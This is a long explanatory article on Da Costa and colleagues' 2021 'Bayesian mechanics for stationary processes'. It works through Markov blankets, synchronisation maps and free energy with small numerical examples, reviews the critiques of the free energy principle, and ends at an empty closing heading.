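# Lancelot Da Costa's "Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes": when a system's internal states can be read as beliefs

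## What the paper claims and the mathematics it needs

Bayesian mechanics is a body of theory on the border of statistical physics and neuroscience. It covers things that persist in a changing environment, such as cells and brains, and the conditions under which an observer can treat their internal physical states as probabilistic beliefs about their surroundings. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, use "belief" to mean only a probability density, so a bacterium can have a belief without thinking.

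A central result of the field comes from Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*. Lancelot Da Costa was then a doctoral student in mathematics at Imperial College London, supervised by two of the co-authors, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and Grigorios Pavliotis, a mathematician who works on equations of motion with random noise. The other co-author was Conor Heins of the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior. They posted a preprint in June 2021, and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* published the paper that December. Da Costa (2023) adapted it as the third chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, which went online in 2024.

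"Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes" considers systems whose overall statistics stay the same over time and whose inside and outside are separated by a boundary in a precise statistical sense. It claims that, under one further condition, the average state of the inside for any given state of the boundary determines the average state of the outside. This is the same average that a Bayesian statistician would infer from looking at the boundary. The authors write that internal states "appear to infer" external ones. The word "appear" is important because the theorem establishes a match between averages and does not describe any calculation inside the system.

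"Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes" builds its argument in three steps. It first sorts the world's variables into external states η, internal states μ and the blanket states b that form the boundary between them, without yet considering motion. It then adds random motion that leaves the overall statistics unchanged, so the boundary lasts as long as the system does. Finally, it splits the boundary into sensory states s and active states a, which allows the system's behaviour to be compared with active inference (a theory of action in neuroscience) and with control engineering. The paper illustrates this with a bacillus, in which the membrane represents the sensory states, the actin filaments of the cell's skeleton represent the active states, and the surrounding medium is external.

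### What Friston had argued before

Friston's free energy principle, which predates the theorem, holds that things which persist behind such a boundary look as if they infer their surroundings. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, offered a "heuristic proof" of the principle and a simulation of a primordial soup. The proof starts from an ergodic system, one whose long-run averages settle down, so that the share of time it spends in a state can serve as that state's probability. Internal and active states then tend to drift towards the regions the system occupies most. Friston next introduced an arbitrary probability density over external states, with the internal states as its parameters, defined a free energy in terms of it, and concluded that the motion must make this density equal to the correct Bayesian answer. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts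 of the Free Energy Principle*, found a counterexample to a lemma on which that conclusion rested.

Meanwhile, Friston (2019) had rebuilt the argument on a much larger scale in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, alongside derivations of quantum, statistical and classical mechanics. He warned that its introductory treatment of the physics "is not rigorous". Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to the critics in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, maintaining that none of the objections refutes the principle. But they conceded in a footnote that one could read the critique as aimed at "implicit assumptions and incomplete (heuristic) proofs" in early versions, and that the 2019 monograph had not been externally peer reviewed and contained at least one technical error. Da Costa recalls concluding, as a master's student working with Friston, that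 the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still needed rigorous foundations.

In 2013 Friston tried to show that short-range forces make boundaries of the right kind almost inevitable. "Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes" (2021) instead assumes the boundary. It also assumes that the system's long-run distribution is Gaussian, a bell curve in as many dimensions as the system has. Given these two assumptions, most of the rest is linear algebra, and the density that was "arbitrary" in 2013 gets an explicit formula. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, likewise describes the inferential reading as following once somebody has supplied the partition.

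That makes the result a conditional theorem, and a much safer one than its predecessors. It gives no reason to expect that any particular cell or brain meets the condition. The theorem also assumes a Gaussian distribution. For other distributions, the authors propose fitting a Gaussian at one of the peaks, which makes the inference approximate.

### The concepts, on one small example

A *steady state* is a probability distribution over the system's states that does not change with time. The molecules in a sealed jar of air never stop moving, but the spread of their speeds stays the same. Ramstead and colleagues point out that "steady" describes the distribution and not the states, though people new to the subject often take it to mean that the system has come to rest.

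For a Gaussian steady state centred on zero, one matrix holds everything there is to know about the distribution. You can write it in two ways. The *covariance* matrix Σ records how strongly each pair of variables varies together. The *precision* matrix Π is its inverse, Π = Σ⁻¹, and the density at a point x is proportional to exp(−½ x·Πx). Da Costa and colleagues use an example with one external, one blanket and one internal variable, and inverting their precision matrix gives the covariances:

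| Pair of variables | Covariance Σ | Precision Π |
|---|---|---|
| η with itself | 0.75 | 2 |
| b with itself | 1 | 2 |
| μ with itself | 0.75 | 2 |
| η and b | −0.5 | 1 |
| b and μ | −0.5 | 1 |
| η and μ | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, the inside and the outside vary together (0.25), but the precision entry for the pair is zero.

The zero means that η and μ are *conditionally independent* given b. Two thermometers in one room rise and fall together, but once you know the room's temperature, one reading gives you no further information about the other. In symbols, p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b), and when this holds, b is a *Markov blanket* between η and μ. We can check this in the example by subtracting the part explained by b from the covariance of η and μ: 0.25 − (−0.5)(−0.5)/1 = 0.

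For any Gaussian, η and μ are independent given b exactly when the precision entry Π_ημ is zero. Sakthivadivel (2026), in *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles*, gives a short proof. With b fixed, the only term in the exponent −½ x·Πx that multiplies η by μ has Π_ημ as its coefficient, so the density splits into a factor for η and a factor for μ exactly when that entry is zero. Zero covariance between η and μ is a different condition and mostly irrelevant here.

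Sakthivadivel also points out that independence at each instant is not equivalent to independence of whole histories. The 2021 theorem uses independence at each instant, but Da Costa now regards independence of whole histories as the proper definition of a boundary.

The *posterior*, p(η | b), is the distribution of the external state η once you know the blanket state b. In the example it is a Gaussian with mean −0.5b and variance 0.5, so if b = 2, the best estimate of η is −1. The average internal state for that b is also −1, by the same arithmetic.

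The usual measure of how far a belief q is from the posterior p is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of log(q/p) under q. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. For example, if the belief about η has mean 0 and the posterior has mean −1, both with variance 0.5, the divergence is 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 nat, the unit used with natural logarithms.

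*Variational free energy* adds to this gap a measure of how improbable the system's own states are:

F(b, μ) = D_KL[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − log p(b, μ)

Here q_μ is the belief that goes with internal state μ. The divergence is never negative, so F is at least −log p(b, μ), the *surprisal* of the blanket and internal states together. In the example, the paper's formula pairs internal state μ with the belief that η has mean μ and variance 0.5. With b fixed at 2, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every state, an internal state of 0 has a divergence of 1 and a surprisal of 3, so F = 4. At −1, the average internal state for this b, the divergence is 0 and the surprisal is 2, so F reaches its minimum of 2.

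Statisticians value free energy because they can rewrite it as an average energy minus an entropy, a form that does not require the posterior. This helps with complicated models, where nobody can compute the posterior. With a Gaussian steady state, the posterior is a one-line formula, so free energy serves more to connect the system to the theory of inference than to calculate anything.

### How the states move

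So far the distribution has stood still and so has everything in it. For the motion, the main case in the paper is the *stationary diffusion*, a process that obeys

dx = f(x) dt + ς dW

where f is the drift (the predictable part of the motion), W is Brownian motion and the matrix ς sets the strength of the noise. Half the covariance of the noise is Γ = ςςᵀ/2. Which drifts are compatible with a given steady state p? Da Costa and colleagues prove in an appendix a version of a known result, the Helmholtz decomposition, and trace the recognition of its importance to work by Graham in 1977. The distribution p is a steady state exactly when the drift has the form (Γ + Q)∇log p, plus correction terms that disappear if Γ and Q are constant. Q can be any antisymmetric matrix, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. For a Gaussian, ∇log p is just −Πx, and the drift becomes

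f(x) = −(Γ + Q)Πx

The Γ part is the *dissipative* flow. Noise alone would spread the distribution out forever. The dissipative flow pushes states back towards the peak at exactly the rate that cancels the spreading.

The Q part is the *solenoidal* flow. Because Q is antisymmetric, the velocity QΠx is always at right angles to Πx, the direction in which probability changes fastest. The flow therefore carries the state along a contour of equal probability, and as much probability enters any region as leaves it. Friston had compared the two flows together to "walking up a winding mountain path".

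For example, take two variables with Π equal to the identity matrix, so that the contours are circles. Let Γ be half the identity, and let Q have rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). At the point (1, 0), the dissipative velocity is (−0.5, 0), straight towards the centre. The solenoidal velocity is (0, 2), at right angles to this and four times as fast. The average path from there spirals inwards counterclockwise. It completes a turn in about 3.1 units of time, ending at roughly a fifth of its starting distance from the centre. Any single path fluctuates randomly around that spiral.

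Without Q, the state drifts back towards the centre and then fluctuates around it, and a film of those fluctuations would look no different in reverse. Without Γ, and hence without noise, the state circles the centre anticlockwise for ever, so a reversed film would show it circling clockwise. The distribution is a steady state in both cases. Physicists call a steady state with solenoidal flow a non-equilibrium steady state, and the paper associates it with the restless behaviour of living things.

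Solenoidal flow can also speed up recovery from a disturbance. Suppose the distribution is long and thin, where Π is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, and Γ is still half the identity. Without Q, a displacement along the long axis decays at a rate of 0.5 and one along the short axis at 4.5. If Q has off-diagonal entries 1 and −1, every displacement decays at an overall rate of 2.5, so the slowest recovery is five times as fast as before. In the simulations of Da Costa and colleagues, though, the system takes a detour after a shock, first winding away from where it will end up.

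In that formula, Π alone determines which variables are conditionally independent and what the averages are for each blanket state, while Γ and Q determine how the system moves. Two systems can therefore have the same conditional averages but move in completely different ways, which matters for everything the theory says about inference.

This also fixes the order in which to examine a system. First, it needs a steady state, at least over the period of interest, because otherwise there is no fixed Π to inspect. Next, with the variables sorted into η, b and μ, one checks for the blanket, which requires η and μ to be independent given b. If they are, one checks whether each average internal state corresponds to a single average external state, so that a function from one to the other (the synchronisation map) exists. Pearson gives these conditions in the same order and adds that the inferential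 reading follows only when all of them hold. Whether a system that meets them is an inferring agent, or only something whose averages correspond, is still partly a matter of judgement.

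## Checking whether a system has a Markov blanket

For a system with a Gaussian steady state, b is a Markov blanket exactly when every entry of Π that pairs an external variable with an internal one is zero. The earlier example had a single such entry. With two external and three internal variables, there is a block of six.

The size of a nonzero entry depends on the units of measurement, so it is easier to judge as a correlation. For one external and one internal variable, −Π_ημ/√(Π_ηη Π_μμ) is their correlation given b. An estimate from recorded data will almost never be exactly zero, so somebody has to choose a threshold below which it counts as zero.

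If you have recordings of the system, you can estimate the covariance Σ and invert it to get Π. If you have linear equations of motion instead, you can write the drift as Jx, where the entry J_ημ is the direct effect of μ on η. You can then solve JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0 for Σ and invert it.

Looking only at J cannot replace this calculation. The states b can fail to separate η and μ even when neither directly influences the other, and can separate them even when one does.

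### Two small counterexamples

Da Costa and colleagues give a system that has a blanket even though its inside and outside drive each other. It uses the precision matrix from the earlier table, with its zero for η and μ. The noise matrix ς is the identity, and the only nonzero entries of Q are 1 and −1, which link η and μ. Putting these into the drift formula gives

dη = −(η + 1.5b + 2μ) dt + dW₁

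db = −(0.5η + b + 0.5μ) dt + dW₂

dμ = (2η + 0.5b − μ) dt + dW₃

A rise in μ pushes η down, and a rise in η pushes μ up just as hard. But once you know the present b, the present μ gives you no further information about the present η.

A pendulum jostled by the air is similar. Its position and velocity each affect how the other changes, but knowing its position at a random moment does not help you guess its velocity. The two influences move the pair around a cycle without making high values of one coincide with high values of the other.

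Now take a system with no direct link at all between inside and outside, where b drives both and neither drives b:

dη = (−η + b) dt + √2 dW₁

db = −b dt + √2 dW₂

dμ = (−μ + b) dt + √2 dW₃

Solving for the covariances gives b a variance of 1, η and μ a variance of 1.5 each, and every pair a covariance of 0.5. Subtracting the part that b explains leaves η and μ with a covariance of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a variance of 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 each, so their correlation given b is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The precision entry for η and μ is −1/6 rather than zero, so b is not a Markov blanket.

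This is because η and μ both depend on past values of b. Similarly, if two stones are lying in the sun, the warmth of one helps you predict the warmth of the other even when you know how bright the sun is now, because both depend on how sunny the last hour was. In the equations, if b is 0 and μ is 2, the best estimate of η is 0.4, because b was probably higher a moment ago.

### The dispute over where blankets come from

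These examples matter because Friston's early work treated the pattern of direct influences as enough to establish a Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues noticed that the literature contained two definitions of a blanket. The 2013 paper required that external states not directly drive internal or active ones, and that internal states not directly drive external or sensory ones. Later papers required internal and external states to be conditionally independent given the blanket in the steady state. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither property implies the other, using linear systems with one external variable (η), one sensory, one active and one internal (μ). One of these systems meets the 2013 condition, but its precision entry for η and μ is −12/85, which gives a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. In another, the entry is zero although η and μ influence each other directly.

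Friston and colleagues accepted that this is "generally true" and narrowed the theory to systems where the blanket emerges from sparse coupling. They then specified a kind of flow that is sufficient for a blanket. It has the 2013 wiring, and no entry of Q links internal or active states to external or sensory ones. This works for linear systems because the direct effect of μ on the external and sensory states is then an invertible matrix times the precision entries that link μ to them, so if the effect is zero, those entries must be zero too.

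Neither of the two small examples satisfies this restriction. When b drives both sides, Q links b to both η and μ, so one of these links is forbidden whether b is called sensory or active. The restriction is needed to derive the blanket from the dynamics, but not for the 2021 theorem, which assumes the blanket.

Biehl and colleagues had examined a stricter version of the restriction on Q, with no links between internal, external and blanket states. Combined with the wiring condition, it leaves a chain in which external states interact with sensory ones, sensory with active, and active with internal. Sensory states then have no direct influence on internal states, and active states have none on external states, so Biehl and colleagues doubted that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit. Friston and colleagues replied that such chains may be common where coupling is short-range. In their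 picture of a bacillus, the membrane shields the active filaments from the medium, and the filaments separate the membrane from the interior. Their looser restriction also allows sensory states to influence internal ones directly, and active states to influence external ones, provided that Q has links within each side.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how often a system would meet such conditions by chance. It studies a deliberately simple case, linear systems whose parts influence each other only weakly, and expands Π in powers of the coupling strength. At first order, the 2013 wiring does produce a blanket. At second order, terms appear that multiply each blanket variable's influence on the outside by its influence on the inside, the same effect as in the system where b drives both sides. An exact blanket then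 requires these terms to cancel, which happens only for particular values of the parameters.

Aguilera and colleagues found some exceptions, including a one-way loop from external to sensory to internal to active states and back again, and a chain with two layers of blanket and symmetric influences between the layers. With stronger coupling, these generally fail too, unless the influences are perfectly symmetric. The restriction on Q is just as narrow, since to first order it prevents active states from directly influencing external ones and sensory states from influencing internal ones. Aguilera and colleagues regard the required symmetry as highly unusual for living things, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings asymmetrically.

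"Rare" here refers to exact blankets, though. If b drives η and μ a tenth as strongly in the example above, the leftover correlation falls from 0.2 to about 0.0025, which is close enough to a blanket for many purposes. A weakly coupled system may fail the theorem's condition by too little for any experiment to detect.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied to Aguilera and colleagues by working out exactly when missing coupling does give a blanket. For a linear system with one external variable, the direct push of μ on η is

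J_ημ = −(Γ_η Π_ημ + Σᵢ Q_ηi Π_iμ)

where the sum runs over every variable except η. If the push is zero, Π_ημ is zero exactly when the sum is zero. In the system where b drives both sides, one term survives: Q_ηb Π_bμ = (−1/2)(−1/3) = 1/6. That is where the precision entry of −1/6 comes from.

They then argued that the sum is more likely to vanish in large systems. If each variable is solenoidally coupled and statistically tied to only a few others, Q and Π consist mostly of zeros. A term in the sum can be nonzero only if Q links its variable i to η and Π links i to μ. In a high-dimensional system with so few links, probably no variable meets both conditions, so the sum vanishes. For nonlinear systems, they also required locality, meaning that the solenoidal coupling between two variables should not depend on the state of a third.

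This is a reasonable argument for parts of a system that are far apart, but I expect it to be weakest where a boundary is thin. A membrane one layer thick touches both sides, so its variables are likely to appear on both lists. The argument also assumes that Π is sparse, which sparse influences do not guarantee. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether this assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like. They agree with Aguilera and colleagues that, in general, causal coupling has no straightforward relationship to conditional independence.

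In *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024) have since proved which conditional independences the wiring guarantees on its own. They draw an arrow for each permitted influence and assume independent noise on each variable. The only conditional independences that hold for every drift that fits the arrows, linear or nonlinear, are those that follow from two variables having no common ancestor, meaning no variable whose influence reaches both. Knowing the present value of a common cause therefore does not make its effects independent in a stationary diffusion, although knowing a common cause does so in an ordinary causal diagram without loops.

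Suppose the blanket consists of all the variables that are neither internal nor external. The wiring then guarantees a Markov blanket only if the world splits into separate systems that never influence each other, with the internal variables in one and the external variables in another. In any other case, whether the blanket exists depends on the actual strengths of the influences and the noise. So a wiring diagram cannot replace the calculation of Π when applying the 2021 theorem.

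### Conditioning on the boundary's history

The problem in the two-stones example was that a snapshot of the sun leaves out the last hour. The obvious remedy is to use the whole history. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues say that a thing can be defined through steady states or through paths, and describe using paths as slightly more straightforward. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) also uses paths, defining a "particle" as something whose internal paths are independent of external paths, given the path of the blanket.

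Da Costa derives this independence from the probability of a path. For a diffusion, that probability depends on the action, which adds up over time how far the actual motion departs from the drift, relative to the noise. If no term of the action contains both η and μ, then for a given path of b and starting state, the probability splits into one factor for the external path and one for the internal path. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an observed blanket path as a known driving force on two independent subsystems.

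In the system where b drives both sides, knowing the whole path of b reduces the correlation between η and μ from 0.2 to zero. Given the starting state, each is a weighted sum of past values of b plus its own noise. The path of b determines both weighted sums, so only the two noises remain, and they are independent. Knowing b over just the last unit of time reduces the correlation to about 0.03.

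The repair requires that η and μ have no direct link and that they never both directly influence the same blanket variable. If they did, that variable's movement would depend on both, and observing it would make η and μ statistically dependent again. The 2013 wiring meets the second condition because external states directly influence only the sensory part of the blanket, and internal states directly influence only the active part.

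Changing the definition also changes which systems pass:

| System | Direct influence between η and μ | Blanket at each instant | Blanket over whole paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| η and μ drive each other | Yes | Yes | No |
| b drives both η and μ | No | No | Yes |

The two definitions give conflicting results for both systems. Defining blankets by paths makes the statistics match the wiring again, as Friston wanted in 2013. But a system that has a blanket by this definition does not necessarily meet the condition of the 2021 theorem, whose averages depend only on the blanket's present state.

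### A test on self-replicating chemical spots

In 2021, Da Costa and colleagues suggested a next step: record a system's inside, outside and interface over time, then test whether the inside and outside are conditionally independent given the interface. In October 2026, Pearson ran a test of this kind on a simulation of the Gray–Scott model, in which two chemicals react and diffuse. The model constantly replenishes one chemical, the substrate. The other, the activator, consumes the substrate to make more of itself. With suitable settings, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. Diffusion couples only neighbouring points, so this is the sort of short-range system in which Friston expected Markov blankets.

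Pearson used a computer to outline each spot. The internal state was the average activator concentration in the spot's core, and the external state was the average in a ring just outside its edge. Pearson chose the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge, as the blanket. The main run produced 96,315 observations of spots.

The steady state here is not Gaussian, so a zero in Π would not be enough to show conditional independence. Pearson instead estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if they are independent. The mutual information between the inside and outside was 0.075 nats. If the flux were a Markov blanket, conditioning on it would have reduced this to about zero, but it rose to 0.130. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead reduced it only slightly, from 0.075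 to 0.061.

Flux is misleading because it depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Suppose you know only that the concentration inside is 3 units higher than outside. If you then learn that the inside is at 5, you know that the outside is at 2, even if the two concentrations were unrelated before. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a *collider*, and conditioning on it creates dependence between those causes. The concentration at the edge is a state of the boundary itself, and it did screen off some of the dependence, but only about a fifth. Pearson still kept flux as the main blanket variable, to avoid being accused of choosing a boundary after seeing the results.

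This would be easy to miss with a cruder method such as a linear test, which made flux look like a partial blanket that removed 38 to 40 per cent of the variance shared by inside and outside. Pearson also checked whether crowding, the age of the spots or the way the computer outlined them could explain the failure, and none did.

A thicker boundary worked much better. Pearson conditioned on both the flux and the average concentrations in a band around the spot, which has a radius of about 21 pixels, and measured the dependence between the core and the ring beyond the band. As a control, Pearson repeated this for disks of the same size where there was no spot.

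| Width of band (pixels) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are noise in the estimates. A band about as thick as the spot's radius makes the inside and outside nearly independent, which fits the idea that local coupling favours blankets when the boundary is thick enough. But the empty disks show the same near-independence with a thinner band. The screening is therefore a property of diffusion in general, so this blanket does a poor job of marking the edge of a *thing*, if that is what a blanket is supposed to do.

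Averaging the concentrations inside and outside the spot discards information. If the two averages depend on each other given the flux, the full concentration patterns must depend on each other at least as much, so averaging can't explain why the flux failed as a blanket. The thick band's success is less secure, because two averages can be independent given the band while the finer patterns behind them are not. The flux's failure also doesn't rule out other descriptions of the edge, since a detailed map of concentrations along it might make the inside and outside independent where the total flux does not. Pearson also conditioned on the boundary at a single instant. Like the two stones, a spot's core and its surroundings may share traces of the boundary's past, which only a test on whole paths could remove.

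## Reading internal states as beliefs about the outside

A boundary can make the inside and outside independent even if the inside reflects nothing about the outside. The next check is whether the average state of the inside determines the average state of the outside.

For each blanket state b, take all the occasions when the blanket is in that state and average the internal states. This gives the expected internal state μ(b), and the same average over external states gives η(b). With a Gaussian steady state and a Markov blanket, both are linear in b:

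μ(b) = −Π_μ⁻¹ Π_μb b

η(b) = −Π_η⁻¹ Π_ηb b

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with vision. The blanket state b is an impression on the retina together with the direction of the eyes, η(b) is the average scene given b, and μ(b) is the average activity in the visual cortex given b. A *synchronisation map* σ is a function that satisfies σ(μ(b)) = η(b) for every b. If it exists, you can work out the average scene from the average cortical activity without looking at the retina.

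### When the map exists

Lemma 2.1 of the 2021 paper shows that the map σ exists if and only if any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. If this condition fails, σ would have to send one expected internal state to two different expected external states, which no function can do. Friston wrote in 2019 that the map's existence "is assured" because every blanket state has a unique pair of most likely states, one internal and one external, but this uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

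The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose two blanket states differ by d and have the same expected internal state. Since Π_μ is invertible, this means Π_μb d = 0. Their expected external states agree exactly when Π_ηb d = 0. So σ exists when every d that satisfies the first equation also satisfies the second, which mathematicians write as ker Π_μb ⊂ ker Π_ηb. To construct σ, find a blanket state that produces the given internal average and look up its external average:

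σ(μ) = Π_η⁻¹ Π_ηb Π_μb⁻ Π_μ μ

Here Π_μb⁻ is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes Π_μb as far as possible when it has no true inverse.

With one external, one internal and one blanket variable, σ fails to exist only if the external average depends on the blanket state b and the internal average does not. In larger systems, σ exists if no two blanket states have the same internal average. Da Costa and colleagues note that this condition holds with probability 1 if the entries of Π_μb are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. But real couplings are not random, and many are probably zero.

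Aguilera and colleagues independently derived the same kind of map, and each group acknowledged the other in a footnote. Aguilera's group also pointed out that the map does not require a Markov blanket. In the earlier system where b drives both sides, b is not a blanket, but the averages of η and μ given b are both 0.5b, so σ(μ) = μ. When b is a blanket, p(η | b) is also the correct posterior for someone who can see both b and μ.

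### From an average to a belief

Da Costa and colleagues assign a belief about the outside to each internal state:

q_μ(η) = N(η; σ(μ), Π_η⁻¹)

The belief assigned to an internal state μ is a Gaussian over external states with mean σ(μ) and covariance Π_η⁻¹. When μ equals μ(b), the average internal state given the blanket state b, the belief's mean is η(b), so it is identical to the posterior and the divergence between them is zero. Free energy F is this divergence plus the surprisal −log p(b, μ). For a fixed b, the surprisal is lowest at the peak of p(μ | b), which is at μ(b) because a Gaussian peaks at its mean. Both terms are therefore lowest at μ(b), and so is F.

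The paper calls μ(b) the unique minimiser of the divergence, but this also requires σ to be one-to-one. Otherwise, several internal states can correspond to the same belief. F still has a unique minimum because of the surprisal.

The belief has the right covariance because Da Costa and colleagues set it equal to the true posterior covariance. When the steady state is Gaussian, that covariance is the same for every blanket state b, so they need to supply only one matrix. The internal state therefore determines only the best estimate, and they supply the degree of confidence themselves.

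The map does not involve motion. Da Costa and colleagues first illustrated it by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian, sorting them by blanket state and averaging within each group. Applying σ to the internal averages gave the external averages only when the lemma's condition held.

Friston's 2013 argument relied on the motion instead. Its lemma described the same flow as descending both surprisal and free energy. This normally requires the gradient of the divergence between belief and posterior to be zero, and Friston took this to mean that belief and posterior were equal. Biehl and colleagues also say in their abstract that the lemma implies equality when it holds, but they prove otherwise in their main text. If the gradient is zero everywhere, the divergence does not depend on the internal or active states, so these states cannot have minimised it. Biehl and colleagues give an example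 in which the divergence can be arbitrarily large.

Friston and colleagues replied that the size of the divergence does not matter, since adding a constant to free energy leaves its gradients unchanged. The size indeed doesn't affect the motion, but that doesn't make the belief more accurate. The 2021 paper avoids the problem by defining the belief so that it is correct at μ(b).

### Individual internal states

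The theorem is about the average internal state for a given b, and individual internal states can be far from that average. Halving the coupling between b and μ in the earlier example makes the rows of Π (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 2), which gives η(b) = −b/2, μ(b) = −b/4 and σ(μ) = 2μ. If b = 2, the expected internal state is −0.5, and the belief it encodes has mean −1 and variance 0.5, the same as the posterior.

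But actual internal states scatter around −0.5 with a variance of 0.5. The map doubles each deviation, so an internal state that is off by ε has a belief whose mean is off by 2ε, with a divergence of 4ε². On average, that is 4 × 0.5 = 2 nats. Weaker coupling makes it much worse:

| Coupling Π_bμ | μ(b) | σ(μ) | Average divergence, actual internal states | Average divergence, always guessing η = 0 |
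|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −b/2 | μ | 0.5 nats | 0.25 nats |
| 0.5 | −b/4 | 2μ | 2 nats | 0.18 nats |
| 0.1 | −b/20 | 10μ | 50 nats | 0.17 nats |

The last column is for a fixed belief with mean 0 and variance 0.5. In all three systems, σ exists and the theorem holds exactly, but this fixed belief, which ignores the internal state, is more accurate on average than the belief assigned to that state.

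This is because applying σ to an internal state means treating that state as an average. If you saw only a single μ in the second system, your best estimate of η would be μ/6 rather than 2μ, since most of the variation in μ is noise.

Adding more internal variables can solve this problem. With 100 internal variables, each coupled to b with strength 0.5 and with independent noise, σ doubles their average, and the expected divergence falls from 2 nats to 0.02 nats. Reading internal states as beliefs is therefore much more plausible for a large population of neurons than for a single noisy variable.

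Biehl and colleagues raised a related objection to the versions of the theory from 2019 onwards, which attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. That state is a function of the blanket state b, so you can calculate it without knowing the actual internal state. They therefore questioned whether the internal states, rather than the blanket states, encode the belief.

Friston and colleagues accept that the inference emerges "only in expectation", and compare this to neuroscientists averaging a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus. This is a fair description of laboratory practice, but an animal has to act on a single response. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) instead uses an "interpretation map" that assigns beliefs to a system's actual states. It builds on work on what properties a system needs before anyone can say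 it has a Bayesian prior.

### A blanket without a map

The map can also fail to exist when the system has a blanket. One example is a chain of four variables, η–s–a–μ, where Π has 2 on the diagonal, 1 between neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The blanket is the pair (s, a). Given the blanket, the expected external state is −s/2 and the expected internal state is −a/2. If a = 0, the expected internal state is 0 for every value of s, but the expected external state is 0 when s = 0 and −1 when s = 2. The map σ would have to send 0 to both 0 and −1, which no function can do.

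The flow that Friston and colleagues proposed as sufficient for a blanket has the same pattern. Its Π has zeros between η and μ, between η and a, and between s and μ, so the external average depends only on s and the internal average only on a. By Lemma 2.1, the map σ cannot exist given the whole blanket unless the outside is independent of the blanket. Adding more internal variables doesn't change this.

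Friston and colleagues' example of a mercury thermometer has this problem. The ambient temperature is external, the mercury's temperature is sensory, its volume is active and the height of the column is internal. They say that the expected height maps to a distribution of ambient temperatures. This works if the mercury's temperature fixes its volume exactly. If the volume also fluctuates independently, the same volume can occur at two different mercury temperatures. The expected height is then the same in both cases, but the expected ambient temperature is different.

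One remedy is to condition on s alone and average over a. In the chain, the expected internal state given s is s/3 and the expected external state is −s/2, so σ(μ) = −1.5μ. Da Costa and colleagues also average over active states given sensory states when they discuss action, though they still assume the map defined by the whole blanket.

Later work treats the map in different ways. Da Costa reprinted the lemma in his thesis, but wrote more loosely in the introduction that a blanket "means that internal states synchronise with external states". The review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) presents the map as the way internal states encode the most probable external state. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes a version in which the belief depends on the most likely internal path. Ramstead and colleagues distinguish path-tracking accounts from mode-tracking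 ones, which concern the most likely states.

Paths still need a condition like the lemma's. If two histories of the boundary lead to the same most likely internal path but different most likely external paths, the internal path cannot determine the external one. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) notes that claims of synchronisation between agents and their environments depend mainly on the existence of such a map from internal to external. It proposes a weaker requirement, that an agent's model and its environment produce the same observations over time, even if their structures differ.

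### Recovery from a surprise

Da Costa and colleagues then simulated how free energy changes after a system encounters an improbable blanket state. They fixed b at an unlikely value, drew the other variables from their distribution given that value, let the system run, and averaged free energy over many such runs. In one simulation, with two variables of each kind, they also replaced the internal state at each moment with its average for the current blanket state. Free energy fell steadily in that simulation, and they describe its overall decrease as "the essence of the free-energy principle".

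"Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes" explains the fall in free energy by noting that free energy is low where the steady-state density is high. When μ(b) replaces the internal state, the divergence is always zero, so free energy changes only with how improbable the blanket state is. The fall therefore means that the blanket is returning to ordinary values, while the beliefs get no more accurate.

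With a single blanket variable, you can calculate the whole curve. Suppose b starts k standard deviations from its mean, and let ρ(t) be the correlation between b at the start and b at time t. The average free energy, measured from its lowest possible value, is

½[1 + (k² − 1)ρ(t)²]

For a linear system starting at k = 4, free energy begins at 8 and ends at 0.5. If b instead starts at its mean, free energy rises from 0 to 0.5. So free energy falls in the simulations because they start b at a surprising value.

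After a shock, the average free energy can also rise temporarily before it settles. Without solenoidal flow, ρ only shrinks towards zero, so the average falls steadily. An example with solenoidal flow is the system with coupling 0.5, where Γ is half the identity and solenoidal entries of 2 and −2 link η and b. After a shock of four standard deviations, the average free energy falls from 8 to 0.5 in about half a unit of time. But b then overshoots its mean, and the average climbs to about 1.25 before settling at 0.5.

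Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that free energy can rise temporarily, and it does so in one of their simulations. In a system with no noise, free energy oscillates forever. In another simulation, with one variable of each kind and no averaging of the internal state, solenoidal flow causes a detour through a region where the system's beliefs are inaccurate.

### Average flow and actual motion

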